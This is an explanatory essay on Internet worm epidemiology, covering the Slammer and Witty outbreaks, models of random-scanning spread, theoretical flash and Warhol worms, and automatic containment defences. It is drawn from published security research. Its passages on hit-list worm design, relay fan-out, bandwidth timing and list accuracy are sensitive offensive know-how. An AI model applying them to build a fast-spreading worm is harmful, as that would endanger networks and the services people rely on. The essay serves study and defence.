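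The flaw in SQL Server needed no connection. One packet, the unit in which networks carry data, was enough to infect a machine, so Slammer sent a copy of itself to one address and went straight on to the next. With its addressing information, the worm took up 404 bytes, compared with about 4,000 for Code Red and 60,000 for Nimda. The only brake on its scanning was the capacity of the infected machine's connection, which makes it a bandwidth-limited worm. A connection of 100 megabits per second could carry at most

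100,000,000/(404 × 8) ≈ 31,000 scans per second.

The fastest machine that the researchers observed sent 26,000, and the average early in the outbreak was about 4,000. Code Red managed about six. Putting Slammer's average into the formula from the random-scanning model gives

K = sN/2^32 = 4,000 × 75,000/4.29 billion ≈ 0.07 per second,

or about 250 per hour. Code Red's K was 1.8 per hour, so Slammer's early growth was roughly 140 times as fast, even though it had only about a fifth as many machines to find.

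Moore and colleagues argue that this speed was not peculiar to one flaw, because other reasonably small worms could scan in a similar way.

### Where the ten-minute figure comes from

The researchers measured the outbreak with network telescopes, which are ranges of mostly unused addresses where almost any arriving packet is suspicious. If a telescope covers a known share of the Internet, researchers can scale up the number of scans it receives to estimate the total. Together, the telescopes available for Slammer covered about 1/16,000 of all addresses. The best early record came from the University of Wisconsin, but its data collection failed briefly two minutes and 40 seconds after the worm began spreading.

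The first analysis of Slammer, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, gives the figures that later accounts repeat. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. After about three minutes the worm was sending more than 55 million scans per second, and within ten minutes it had infected over 90 percent of vulnerable machines.

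The 90 percent figure appears to rest on the researchers' calculation that, at 55 million scans per second, the worm would cover over 90 percent of the Internet in a little more than ten minutes. They could estimate the total scanning rate well, but they could not tell when a particular machine became infected. Because of mistakes in Slammer's random-number generator, each copy tried only part of the address space, and many copies never reached a telescope. The figure of 75,000 machines is a minimum, since it counts the 74,856 infected addresses that the telescopes detected in the first half hour.

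### What the model predicts

If infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, K was ln 2/8.5, or 0.0815 per second. Starting from one machine, with 75,000 vulnerable, the logistic formula gives

t = (ln 74,999 + ln 9)/0.0815 = (11.2 + 2.2)/0.0815 ≈ 165 seconds

to infect 90 percent, or about 2.7 minutes.

The 8.5 seconds may be mislabeled as a doubling time, however. Moore and colleagues also report that each infected machine initially infected seven others per minute. At that rate (K = 7 per minute), infections double every 5.9 seconds and multiply by 2.7 every 8.6 seconds, which is 1/K. The same mistake would explain the 37-minute doubling time that the researchers gave for Code Red. A blog post, *The math behind Flash Worms*, quotes a later paper that calls Slammer's 8.5 seconds a "time constant", the usual name for 1/K.

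| | If 8.5 seconds is the doubling time | If 8.5 seconds is 1/K |
|---|---|---|
| K per minute | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Doubling time | 8.5 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Share infected after one minute | 0.2 percent | 1.5 percent |
| Share infected after two minutes | 19 percent | 95 percent |
| Time to 90 percent | 2.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

An average of 4,000 scans per second and 75,000 vulnerable machines imply a doubling time of about ten seconds, which is closer to the first column. K = 7 at that scanning rate would require about 125,000 vulnerable machines, which is possible because the telescopes missed an unknown number. The scanning rates therefore can't establish which estimate is right. Either way, the simple model predicts saturation in under three minutes.

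### How the worm got in its own way

The real outbreak took longer because Slammer overloaded the networks it was using. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, by Weaver, Staniford and colleagues, reports that the worm followed the model for only about the first 40 seconds, after which local links began to fill up.

Machines in an office or university usually share one outgoing link, and a single copy of Slammer could send more data than such a link could carry. Infecting a second machine at the same site therefore added hardly any scans. The model assumes that every newly infected machine adds its full scanning rate to the total, which stopped being true within a minute.

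If 75,000 machines had each kept sending 4,000 scans per second, the total would have been 300 million per second. The measured peak was 55 million, less than a fifth of that, or about 730 scans per second per machine.

Once the total scan rate stops rising, the outbreak finishes much more slowly. In the first column of the table, the worm takes 27 seconds to get from 50 to 90 percent. At a constant 55 million scans per second, each address is scanned every 78 seconds on average, and the same step takes about two minutes. Even if the worm had infected no machines before reaching full speed at three minutes, it would have found 90 percent of its victims about three minutes later. Ten minutes is therefore probably a conservative estimate. *Coupled Kermack-McKendrick models for randomly scanning and bandwidth-saturating internet worms* adds a bandwidth limit to the epidemic equations, and the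 result fits Slammer's measured total.

The measured total may be too low. Wei and Mirkovic (2008), in *Correcting Congestion-Based Error in Network Telescope's Observations of Worm Dynamics*, point out that the traffic recorded by the Wisconsin telescope peaked at one gigabit per second. This is a standard capacity for a network link, so the telescope's connection probably filled up and some of the worm's scans never reached it.

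### Filtering, outages and what a quieter worm could have done

Defenders reacted quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour, many sites had set their routers and firewalls to discard Slammer's packets, though Weaver and colleagues date the substantial response to two or three hours after the release. The filters greatly reduced the traffic but saved almost no machines, because the worm had already infected nearly every machine it could. Weaver and colleagues estimate that defenders had between 30 seconds and a minute to act, so only an automatic system could have responded in time.

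Slammer was also unusually easy to filter without disrupting other traffic, because its packets were easy to recognise and used a network port that carried little else of importance. Moore and colleagues note that if the flaw had been in web servers, or in the system that translates site names into addresses, filtering could have done more harm than the worm by blocking legitimate traffic.

Slammer had no payload, but it put database servers out of action and cut many sites off from the Internet. Part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed, airlines cancelled flights, and emergency dispatchers in Bellevue, Washington, lost the use of their data-entry terminals. Most of these problems began inside the affected organisations. A few infected machines sending at full speed could fill a site's outgoing link or crash its network equipment, which cut off every other machine at the site.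 At the University of California, Berkeley, staff had to reset several switches after removing the infected machines. The backbones, the large links that carry traffic between networks, generally handled the extra traffic.

These outages show that a worm can disrupt a service without infecting the computers that run it. Slammer's author had little control over which services failed, because that depended on which organisations had connected important systems to networks with an unpatched database.

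People noticed Slammer because it kept scanning after it had run out of machines to infect. Moore and colleagues think that if it had stopped after ten minutes and stayed dormant on its 75,000 machines, defenders would have needed hours or days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines.

### Witty: a small population with one day's notice

Attackers had seen little point in writing a worm for software that ran on fewer than about 20,000 machines, since random scans would hardly ever hit one. Moore and colleagues also calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population that small in under an hour.

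Witty confirmed this fourteen months later. It attacked BlackICE and RealSecure, two security products from Internet Security Systems (ISS) that inspected incoming traffic for signs of attack. The flaw was in the code that inspected messages from a chat program. Witty, like Slammer, fit in a single packet, so a machine could be infected just by inspecting that packet.

*Analyzing the Attacker* (Weaver and Ellis, 2004) gives Witty's timeline. The company eEye found the flaw on 8 March 2004, and ISS released corrected versions of its software the next day. eEye published a description of the flaw on 18 March, and someone released the worm on the evening of 19 March. The corrected software had been available for ten days, but the release notes for BlackICE did not mention a security fix, so customers had no particular reason to hurry until the day before the attack.

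Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, estimate that the worm infected at most 12,000 machines. The number of active infections levelled off after about 45 minutes, when most of the vulnerable machines had been infected. Every infected machine was running security software, so its owner had made some effort to protect it. Shannon and Moore conclude that the system of expecting users to apply patches in time has "failed spectacularly".

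Estimates of how many machines Witty infected are more reliable than estimates of how fast it scanned. Witty filled the main telescope's 100-megabit link after about 800 seconds, and simply scaling up from the packets that got through gives three million scans per second. Wei and Mirkovic's correction raises this to ten million, close to the 11 million that Shannon and Moore report. But the correction raises the number of infected machines only from 11,326 to 11,516, because a telescope can lose most of a machine's packets and still detect the machine.

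Witty also had a gap in its coverage because its random-number generator could never produce about 10 percent of Internet addresses, as Kumar, Paxson and Weaver found in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (2005). Most vulnerable machines at those addresses were safe however long the worm ran. An attacker who had to disable nearly every target could fail because of a mistake like this one.

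### The first ten seconds

The telescope recorded 110 machines infected with Witty in the first ten seconds and 160 after 30 seconds, before the usual S-shaped growth began. Random scanning from one machine cannot explain this if each victim has one address. With 12,000 such victims among 4.29 billion addresses, about one scan in 358,000 finds a vulnerable machine. At 970 scans per second, Witty's average at its peak, the first hit would take about six minutes. Shannon and Moore put the odds of 110 infections in ten seconds by random scanning at worse than one in 10^607. They concluded that the attacker had launched Witty using either a list of vulnerable machines or machines the attacker already controlled.

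Weaver and Ellis preferred the second explanation, because this flaw made it hard to find vulnerable machines in advance without infecting them. Kumar and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after studying the worm's packets. A Witty packet contained parts of several successive random numbers, from which they could recover the exact state of the generator on the machine that sent it. They could then replay what the machine had done and work out how many packets it had sent, when it had last been restarted and how many disks it had.

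One machine sent valid copies of the worm, but to addresses in a pattern that the real worm never produced. Kumar and colleagues identified it as "Patient Zero", the computer from which the attacker launched Witty. Its own address belonged to a European Internet provider, and the researchers passed the details to law enforcement.

Kumar and colleagues also found 135 infected machines at a single US military installation, 110 of which had appeared in the first ten seconds. These machines were running the complete worm, including the code that damaged disks, so the attacker probably did not control them beforehand. They inferred that Patient Zero had worked through a list of known targets at the base. They speculated that the attacker was an ISS insider, who could have known about both the flaw and the customer.

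Errata Security (2014) offered a simpler explanation, which is probably right. Some of the vulnerable products were sensors that inspected all the traffic on a network, so a packet sent to any address on that network could infect them. A sensor watching 65,536 addresses was 65,536 times as easy to hit as an ordinary computer. The Army had many sensors watching very large blocks of addresses. Errata Security cites a CAIDA estimate that 90 percent of sensors watching 65,536 addresses would have been infected within 1.2 seconds. If this explanation is right, the steep early growth was an outbreak among sensors, and the slower growth that followed was a separate outbreak among ordinary machines.

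The evidence for this comes from the data Witty used to pad its packets, which was whatever was in the sending machine's memory. Some of that padding passed from each machine to those it infected. If the attacker had infected a hundred machines directly, there should be about a hundred different versions of the inherited padding. Errata Security found two, both from Army sensors. It also traced four generations of infection within the first third of a second.

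Kumar and colleagues considered whether sensors could explain the early infections, but rejected the idea because many of the early victims started scanning before any infectious packet had reached their own block of 65,536 addresses. But according to Errata Security, the Army placed sensors at bases around the country and managed them through addresses belonging to Fort Huachuca in Arizona. If so, the packets that infected a sensor would have gone to the network it was monitoring, not to the Fort Huachuca addresses.

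If this is correct, the burst does not show that the attacker had prepared a list, which removes one of the two reasons to suspect an insider. The other reason, how quickly the worm was written, is still suggestive. Weaver and Ellis thought the worm's author might have had advance access to the disclosure, but they also considered it plausible that a skilled programmer had written and tested the worm in under two days.

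Witty's fast start saved it only an estimated 20 to 30 minutes. With 970 scans per second and 12,000 vulnerable machines, K is 0.16 per minute. The model then gives 71 minutes to reach 90 percent from one infected machine and 42 minutes from 110. The second figure is close to what Shannon and Moore observed, but the worm initially spread faster than the model predicts. By 1,000 seconds it had infected about a third of its eventual victims at ordinary addresses, compared with 12 percent in the model. A higher early rate would shrink the estimated head start from about 30 minutes to about 20. Weaver and Ellis, who believed that the attacker had seeded the worm deliberately, called the seeding "almost superfluous".

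### Destroying a machine and spreading from it

Witty was the first widespread Internet worm with a destructive payload. A worm that ruins a machine immediately can't use it to infect others, so a destructive worm has to delay the damage if it is to spread widely. Witty sent 20,000 copies of itself, tried to overwrite a random 64-kilobyte piece of a disk, and repeated both steps until the machine crashed or somebody restarted it.

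The damage to each machine was mild at first. The worm sent about 358,000 packets on average, over 18 rounds, to find one new victim. In each round it picked one of eight possible disk numbers, and if no disk had that number, it damaged nothing. Kumar and colleagues examined 100 infected machines and found that 52 had a single disk. On those machines only one attempt in eight succeeded, so by the time the worm found its next victim, it had overwritten about two small pieces of the disk, which most machines could survive.

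Infected machines could not survive Witty's disk overwrites indefinitely. Over twelve hours, a machine with one disk that sent packets at the overall average of 357 per second would have suffered nearly 100 overwrites. Half of Witty's hosts were inactive by then. Filtering and clean-up contributed, but Shannon and Moore believe the main reason was that the payload crashed the machines. The damage limited how long the worm stayed active but not how far it spread, because the spread was largely over after 45 minutes. Damaging hosts would interfere even less with the spread of a faster worm, because its hosts need to keep working for only a few minutes.

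### Reach, effect and duration compared

| | Slammer | Witty |
|---|---|---|
| Time between patch and release | About six months | Ten days |
| Infected machines | At least 75,000 | About 12,000 |
| Time to infect most of them | Under ten minutes | About 45 minutes |
| Effect on an infected machine | Overload, with no deliberate damage | Gradual destruction of data |
| Effect on others | Lost connections, failed cash machines and dispatch terminals, cancelled flights | More than 90 gigabits per second of unwanted traffic at the peak |
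| Duration | Filters cut the traffic within hours | Half of the hosts inactive after twelve hours, many permanently |

Slammer reached more machines and disrupted more people than Witty, but it did not damage the data on its hosts. Witty did lasting harm to a much smaller group by overwriting files. Restarting a machine would not restore those files, so recovery depended on backups and on someone having the time to rebuild each machine. Shannon and Moore tracked when Witty's hosts stopped sending packets, which does not show when their owners had them working again.

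It was technically possible for one worm to combine Slammer's properties with Witty's. In eWeek's *Report Says Military Computers Helped Spread Witty Worm*, Weaver says that Witty was better written than Slammer and could have spread as fast if it had attacked more widely used software. Witty's reach was small because it attacked software from ISS, which had far fewer customers than Microsoft.

ISS customers may still have been worth attacking. Weaver and Ellis considered the possibility that Witty was meant to disable ISS sensors while a separate attack went after a chosen target, though they had no evidence of a second attack. A worm used this way would need to disable only the sensors that would have revealed the other attack, not the victim's important systems.

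## Flash worms: how fast could an attack spread in theory?

Slammer spread in about ten minutes without being given its victims' locations in advance. Researchers had already estimated how much faster a worm could spread with that information. In August 2001, a few weeks after Code Red, Nicholas Weaver of the University of California, Berkeley, described a worm that could infect every vulnerable machine on the Internet in about 15 minutes. He named it the Warhol worm, after the saying, usually credited to Andy Warhol, that everyone will be famous for 15 minutes. Such a worm "could cause maximum damage before people could respond", he told Science News.

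In *Flash Worms*, a message to a security mailing list on 16 August, Staniford (2001) said that his company, Silicon Defense, had come up with a variant that would need less than 30 seconds to spread. He called it a flash worm. Three years later, he and others cut the estimate to about half a second.

### A partial list: the Warhol worm

A Warhol worm skips the slow early stage of random scanning by starting with a hit-list of likely vulnerable machines that the attacker prepared before releasing the worm. Its copies then divide up the search of the rest of the Internet so that they seldom try the same address twice.

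In their 2002 paper, Staniford and colleagues simulated such a worm in a population of 300,000 vulnerable machines. Each infected machine made 100 scans per second, and the hit-list had 10,000 entries. The worm infected 99.99 percent of the population in about 15 minutes.

The logistic formula gives an idea of how much each feature contributed. At this scanning rate K is about 25.1 per hour, so a random scanner starting from one machine reaches 99.99 percent in

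t = (ln 299,999 + ln 9,999)/25.1 ≈ 0.87 hours,

or 52 minutes. If it starts with 10,000 machines already infected, the first term shrinks from ln 299,999 to ln 29, and the time falls to 30 minutes. The other 15 minutes of savings must come mainly from dividing up the search, which avoids much of the wasted scanning near the end of an outbreak.

A news report, *Researchers predict worm that eats the Internet in 15 minutes* (Messmer, 2002), made the result sound bigger. Messmer wrote that the researchers had simulated an attack on ten million machines that infected more than nine million in about 15 minutes, but the simulation in their paper had 300,000 machines.

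### A full list: from searching to delivering

A flash worm starts with a list of all its targets, so it doesn't need to search. To see how much work this saves, suppose that a worm makes S random scans in total. The chance that all of them miss a particular address is about e^(−S/2^32). Finding 95 percent of the vulnerable machines means bringing this chance down to 5 percent, which takes

S = 2^32 × ln 20 ≈ 12.9 billion scans.

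With a perfect list of a million vulnerable machines, a worm needs only about a million deliveries.

The time to saturation then depends on how quickly each infected machine can send copies, how long a copy takes to cross the network, and how many steps separate the first machine from the last. Each new copy receives part of the list. If every machine infects ten others, seven steps are enough to reach ten million machines.

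The original note on flash worms, by Staniford, Gary Grim and Roelof Jonkman, took web servers as its example. The blog post *An overview of Flash Worms* reproduces extracts, including the estimate that a list of some 12 million servers would take up 48 megabytes. In 2002 Staniford and colleagues worked through the case of a zero-day in Microsoft's IIS, which ran on about 26 percent of these servers, or some three million machines. They assumed a worm of 5 kilobytes and infected machines with home connections of 256 kilobits per second, half of which the worm could use. Sending ten copies then takes

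10 × 5,000 × 8/128,000 ≈ 3.1 seconds,

and seven such steps take about 22 seconds. Allowing some extra time for delays, they arrived at a limit of 30 seconds.

### How the estimate fell to half a second

In *The Top Speed of Flash Worms*, Staniford, Moore and colleagues (2004) wrote that they had "grossly over-estimated" how long a flash worm would take to spread. Slammer and Witty had shown that a whole worm could fit in one packet, and Slammer's was only 404 bytes long. The researchers also had better data on network delays, from 182 million measurements made in February 2004, and on sending rates, from the machines that Witty had infected.

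A packet took a measured average of 103 milliseconds to cross the Internet. In that time a fast machine could send 277 copies of Slammer, so it made little sense for each machine to infect only ten others and leave the rest to later steps. The 2004 design instead uses two steps, in which the first machine infects about 9,260 relays and each relay infects 107 more machines, for a total of about a million.

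A simple calculation with average values splits the time into three delays.

| Stage | What has to happen | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sending from the first machine | 9,260 packets of 832 bytes leave at 750 megabits per second | 0.08 seconds |
| Relaying | Each relay sends 107 packets of 404 bytes at about 1.1 megabytes per second | 0.04 seconds |
| Crossing the network twice | Two trips of 103 milliseconds | 0.21 seconds |
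| Total | | 0.33 seconds |

The paper gives the relay speed as one megabit per second (1 Mbps), which appears to be a unit error. The packet rate it takes from Witty, 1,000 packets per second of 1,090 bytes each, is 1.09 megabytes per second, nearly nine times the stated speed. At one megabit per second, relaying would take 0.35 seconds and the total would be 0.63 seconds, longer than the paper's final result.

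That result comes from a simulation that used measured variation instead of averages, because some packets take much longer than 103 milliseconds and some relays are faster than others. Over 100 runs, the simulated worm infected 95 percent of the million machines in 510 milliseconds and 99 percent in 1.2 seconds. The last few machines took longer because some parts of the Internet had very poor connections.

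Most Internet services can't be attacked with a single packet because they use TCP, which requires two machines to exchange messages to open a connection before sending data. The researchers accounted for this by tripling the network delay. The simulated worm then needed 1.3 seconds to reach 95 percent and 3.3 seconds to reach 99 percent. These times are for a worm of about 600 bytes. A larger one would take longer to send and would lose more copies on the way. If the network drops one packet in 200, about 19 percent of 43-packet copies will be incomplete on the first attempt.

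The half-second figure also depends on the attacker knowing which machines have fast connections and using only those as relays. The simulated relays came from the fastest 5 percent of Witty's victims. Over 60 percent of those victims sent only 11 to 60 packets per second, and relays that slow would need 0.7 to 3.6 seconds to send their 107 copies. A worm with ordinary relays would take seconds instead of half a second, which is still too fast for a human defender to react.

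A later paper, *Top speed of flash worms revisited* (Nicol, 2006), looked for faster spread by using information about bandwidth and delays to plan the order in which machines send their copies. The planned worm spread five times as fast as an unplanned one among 2,500 machines, and nearly twice as fast among a million, where only the delays from the first machine were known.

Ha and Ngo, in *On the trade-off between speed and resiliency of Flash worms*, asked whether the attacker needs such a powerful first machine. They designed a worm that spread faster than the 2004 design when all machines had the same modest connection. By their calculation, the older design could need a first machine with 60 times the bandwidth to match that speed.

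An attacker still couldn't get the half-second result from a slow machine, because the first machine has to send out the list, and a million addresses take up 4 megabytes. By Ha and Ngo's formula, that step alone takes 4 seconds at one megabyte per second, or 32 seconds at one megabit per second.

### What an imperfect list costs

All these times assume that every machine on the list is vulnerable. Real lists contain mistakes and go out of date as people patch, move or switch off their machines. A bad entry near the start of the spread harms the attack most, because the worm also misses every machine it would have reached through that entry.

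Staniford and colleagues measured in 2004 how bad entries in the target list limit a flash worm's spread. If a fraction σ of the entries is bad and the errors are spread evenly, a machine i steps from the start gets the worm with probability (1 − σ)^i, because it and every machine before it on the path must be vulnerable. With 20 percent bad entries, a machine at the second step has a 0.8² = 64 percent chance of infection, so a two-step worm misses about 36 percent of its list. That 36 percent consists of the 20 percent that were never vulnerable and another 16 percent that were vulnerable but had a bad entry as their relay.

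The paper compares this with a binary spread, in which each machine infects only two others. Reaching a million machines then takes 20 levels, counting the first machine. A machine at the last level has a 0.8^19, or 1.4 percent, probability of infection, and the worm misses about 98 percent of the whole list. The table also includes the seven-step pattern assumed in 2001. All the values come from the formula and apply only if the worm does nothing to make up for failed infections.

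| Pattern of spread | List missed with 1 percent bad entries | With 5 percent | With 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, as in the 2004 design | 2 percent | 10 percent | 36 percent |
| Seven steps, ten new machines each | 7 percent | 30 percent | 78 percent |
| Twenty levels, two new machines each | 17 percent | 60 percent | 98 percent |

An attacker can make a worm less fragile, but this usually slows it down. Ha and Ngo show that the expected number of infections is highest when the first machine contacts every target itself, because a bad entry in the target list then affects no other target. With Slammer's packet size and the 2004 paper's connection of 750 megabits per second, contacting a million machines this way would take about 4.3 seconds. They also describe designs that reach almost as many machines in less time. An attacker who is only trying to outrun people can accept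 a few extra seconds in exchange for a more reliable attack.

A worm that only follows its list can't infect machines missing from it, whereas a random scanner can eventually find machines its author didn't know about. If 10 percent of the vulnerable machines are not on the list, the worm can infect at most 90 percent. This limit matters a great deal to an attacker who has to disable nearly every target at once.

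### The objections of 2001

Michal Zalewski doubted the 30-second claim in a reply on the mailing list. He wrote that the Internet "is not perfect" and that outages, overloaded links, firewalls and the variety of systems would all slow a worm or limit its reach. He thought it unlikely that any worm in the next two years would both reach saturation in less than 10 to 20 hours and attack more than a million machines. Slammer appeared 17 months later and spread far faster than that, but it infected far fewer than a million machines.

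In his answer, Staniford narrowed the claim to machines that were online, vulnerable to the exploit and open to attack from the Internet, and that had fixed public addresses. He said the worm would reach all the machines it was ever going to reach in about 30 seconds, but these could be far fewer than all the machines with the flaw. Zalewski then cited Polpak, a large Polish network whose international links lost 50 to 60 percent of packets at busy times. Staniford agreed that the worm would not infect such networks very quickly, but thought that once a copy or two got in, it would soon infect most of the remaining machines.

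Congestion was a more general worry. Robert Graham agreed with Zalewski that the Internet's behaviour was hard to predict, and said nobody would know for sure until someone released such a worm. Staniford (2001), in *Flash Worms and congestion*, responded with a 30-second timetable for infecting four million servers in seven steps. The first three steps would take one second each, and the rest would take 2, 5, 15 and 5 seconds. The final step would need about 24 gigabits per second, which might clog some backbone links. But he expected copies to attack addresses close to their own, so most of the late traffic would stay inside local networks and the backbones would carry only a few gigabits per second.

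Staniford admitted that he was guessing about what the backbones could carry. Later evidence supports his guess, at least for a small worm. The 2004 design needs about 10 gigabits per second in total, and the backbones generally handled Slammer, which peaked at 165. A relay with a short list also stops once it has sent its copies, whereas Slammer kept scanning and congested the local links it depended on.

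Jose Nazario objected that worm growth follows an S-shaped curve and does not stay exponential. This is true of random scanners, but the objection is weaker against a flash worm, whose deliveries are planned in advance with few repeated attempts.

Bruno Treguier raised a more serious objection, that a vulnerable server helps the worm spread only if it can attack other machines once infected. A web server normally answers connections and rarely needs to start one, so its owner can block it from starting any. Staniford called this an excellent defence and accepted that, if it became common, a worm would need changes that made it slower. Vern Paxson doubted that it would become common, arguing that large sites would struggle to maintain a coherent security policy and that many small sites would never have one.

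Dyson (2001), in *What, Me Worry About Warhol Worms?*, listed similar problems for Weaver's slower design and expected them to slow it at least tenfold. Slammer spread in less than 15 minutes without a hit list, so Dyson underestimated how fast a worm could spread. But Dyson also predicted that programming mistakes would get in the way, as they had in every earlier worm, and both Slammer and Witty had faulty random-number generators. A flash worm would be particularly exposed to such mistakes because its author could not test it at full scale without revealing the attack.

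### Has there been a flash worm?

In 2002 Mikko Hyppönen of the security company F-Secure told Messmer that no flash worm had appeared yet, but that one probably would now that a paper had described them. Network Associates, another security company, saw "a big step between theory and practice". Staniford and colleagues knew of none as of October 2004, and Ha and Ngo still called such worms hypothetical. There seems to be no publicly documented case since.

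Witty came closest to being a flash worm. CAIDA contrasts Witty's 110 early infections with Code Red, Nimda and Slammer, which all began from a few machines. Even if the attacker used a list of targets for those 110, Witty found most of its other victims by scanning at random. If the Army's network sensors explain the early burst, the attacker may not have used a list.

The absence of flash worms is weak evidence that they can't work. An attacker with an exploit good enough for one may prefer to use it quietly on a few chosen targets. Ordinary scanning worms have also spread faster than human defenders could react, so attackers have less reason to do the extra work a flash worm requires.

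The half-second figure is based on the Internet of 2004, and some of its assumptions hold better today than others. The assumed network delay holds best because physics limits how far delay can fall. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a trip of 10,000 kilometres takes at least 50 milliseconds, and two such trips take at least a tenth of a second. A connection of 750 megabits per second was exceptional in 2004, but ordinary rented servers now have similar bandwidth.

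The assumptions about targets are harder to judge. The estimate assumes a million machines that share one flaw, accept connections from unknown computers and can pass the worm on. Many computers now sit behind home routers or company firewalls that block unexpected connections, although some kinds of software still run on large numbers of exposed machines. Once a patch exists, automatic updates also make a list of vulnerable machines go out of date faster. IPv6, the newer internet addressing scheme, has 2^128 addresses, too many to scan at random, so a worm spreading over it would need a list or some other source of targets.

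### Speed after release, preparation before it

The list accounts for most of the difference between Slammer's ten minutes and the theoretical half-second. The attacker searches for targets before releasing a flash worm instead of after, and also has to work out which machines have good connections and plan the spread. The estimates don't include the time this takes. A product manager at the security company Trend Micro told Messmer that designing such an attack would take "a ton of research".

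In 2002 Staniford and colleagues thought an attacker could prepare a list of targets with little fear of detection, because suspicious probing was so common that most people ignored it. Two years later Staniford and colleagues put more emphasis on the chance of detection, pointing out that the list would probably include some honeypots, decoy machines that defenders set up to attract and record attacks. They concluded that the best hope at the time was to prevent the attacker from getting the list.

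A defender who notices someone looking for a certain kind of server may learn which software interests them, but not what the flaw is or when the attack will come. Making a more accurate list of targets probably requires closer contact with them, which gives defenders more to notice.

A target list also becomes less accurate the longer an attacker waits to use it. After Code Red's first outbreak, owners fixed or removed vulnerable machines at a rate of up to 0.36 percent of the remaining ones per hour. At that rate, 16 percent of an initially perfect list would be out of date after two days, and a two-step worm would miss 29 percent of the entries. After 11 days it would miss 85 percent. A list for a zero-day would last longer because there would be no patch to install, but it would still become less accurate as machines changed addresses or went offline. An attacker who needs to reach nearly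 every target therefore has to complete a large survey and use the results soon, without alerting the people who run the targets.

The extra speed gives the attacker almost no advantage against human defenders, since even Slammer infected most of its victims before anyone could respond. It matters only against automatic defences that can act within seconds. But if defenders detect the preparation, they may have days or weeks to react instead of half a second.

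## Can automatic defences react in time?

Slammer spread in about ten minutes and a flash worm might take less than a second, so a defence that waits for a person to notice either one will come too late. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues simulated an ideal automatic system for containment, or blocking a worm's traffic, to find out how fast a real one would have to be. They focused on containment because they did not expect prevention to get rid of widespread flaws, and the slow repairs after Code Red suggested that fixing machines would not stop an outbreak in progress.

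### Blocking machines or blocking the worm

The simulated worm resembled Code Red. It could infect 360,000 vulnerable machines, and each infected machine made ten scans per second. When a machine became infected, every vulnerable machine received a warning after a set reaction time and acted on it at once. The researchers called a defence completely effective if, in at least 95 percent of simulated outbreaks, the worm infected no more than 1 percent of the vulnerable machines within 24 hours.

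One study compared two kinds of warning. In address blocking, the warning identifies an infected machine, and all the others then ignore that machine. In content filtering, the warning describes a pattern in the worm's code, and every machine then discards anything that matches.

Address blocking worked only with a reaction time under 20 minutes. The random-scanning model explains why. Here

K = 3,600 × 10 × 360,000/2^32 ≈ 3.0 per hour,

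so an infected machine takes 1/K, or about 20 minutes, to find its first victim, and the outbreak dies out if the others start ignoring it sooner than that. With a longer reaction time R, the worm eventually infects a share z of its targets, where

z = 1 − e^(−KRz).

This gives 59 percent for a reaction time of 30 minutes and 94 percent for an hour. (Moore and colleagues write that any reaction time over 20 minutes would eventually let the worm infect every target. But under their rules each infected machine can scan only for a limited time, so some targets escape.)

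Content filtering allowed a reaction time of up to two hours, because recognising one copy of the worm is enough to stop all the others, including copies on machines nobody has yet identified as infected. This advantage disappears if every copy looks different.

Faster worms leave defenders much less time. At 100 scans per second, address blocking had to start within 3 minutes and filtering within 18 minutes to hold the worm to 10 percent of its targets. (The paper also gives 18 minutes for filtering to hold it to 1 percent, but scaling down the two-hour result gives 12.) At 1,000 scans per second, filtering had to start within 2 minutes. For a worm with Slammer's early K of 0.07 per second, by the same reasoning, address blocking would have to start within about 14 seconds. Filtering would have to start within about 90 seconds to hold an average outbreak to 1 percent.

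### How much of the network has to take part

Those results assume that everyone takes part. To test a more realistic case, Moore and colleagues mapped the Internet using routing data from the day of the Code Red outbreak. The map contained 11,582 separately run networks, and they placed 338,652 of the worm's actual victims on it. They then gave filters to only some of the networks, with a reaction time of two hours.

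The worm infected more than a quarter of its targets within a day even when 75 percent of customer networks filtered traffic at their own borders. Filters at the 40 best-connected Internet providers kept infections below 5 percent. Filtering at large providers is more effective because they also carry traffic between other networks. The ten best-connected providers alone are on almost 90 percent of the routes between vulnerable machines.

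Even the top 100 providers, however fast they reacted, could not hold infections below 18 percent against a worm making 100 scans per second. Their filters missed about 1 percent of the routes between machines, and a fast worm could infect many machines through them in 24 hours. Moore and colleagues concluded that containment would have to start automatically within minutes and cover nearly all Internet paths, which would require extensive cooperation between providers.

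Paxson pointed out that an attacker could exploit cooperation by sending a false warning that makes a network block legitimate traffic. He suggested that warnings should carry proof of infection that others can check, but checking takes time.

### Detecting a flash worm and stopping it

Decoy machines are good at detecting worms that scan at random. If decoys occupy n addresses, a worm will on average have infected about 1/n of its targets when it first hits a decoy. With 1,000 decoy addresses, a worm like Slammer would have infected about 75 machines by then. Decoys still catch new attacks. In October 2026, Amazon's decoys recorded an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the web programming language PHP, four days before the flaws became public, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*.

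A flash worm doesn't guess addresses, so it rarely contacts unused ones or makes failed connections. This makes it harder to detect, because many detectors look for those signs. In their 2004 paper, Staniford and colleagues expected two kinds of detector to notice it anyway. One looks for the same content repeated across many connections, but it needs a number of copies before it can identify a worm. The other is a decoy that the attacker has put on the target list by mistake.

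A decoy might recognise the attack immediately, but its warning has to cross the same network as the worm. In the 2004 design, the second wave of infections follows the first by about a tenth of a second. A warning sent the instant a decoy received its copy would reach other networks at about the same time as the second wave, leaving no time to analyse the attack, check the warning or switch on a filter. Staniford and colleagues concluded that networks would probably have to hold suspicious traffic until they could tell whether it was a worm.

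The paper's figures for network delay allow a rough estimate of how much this would slow users down. If networks held the first packet to any unfamiliar machine for one second, a first request and reply that normally take about 0.2 seconds would take 1.2 seconds, or six times as long. Later packets between the same machines could pass freely. But opening a web page can involve several servers, and if a browser had to contact five new ones in turn, the page would appear five seconds late. Delaying only the opening of connections would not slow a single-packet worm like Slammer, which opens none. Lookups of site names don't usually open connections either, so they would have to be delayed too.

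Delaying only 1 percent of first contacts would bother far fewer people, but it would work only if the worm's packets were among that 1 percent. Staniford and colleagues thought an attacker's best choice would be to ignore the defence, treat protected machines as if they were patched, and infect the rest as quickly as possible. Delaying traffic would therefore mainly protect the networks that accepted the delay.

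### Defences that are already in place

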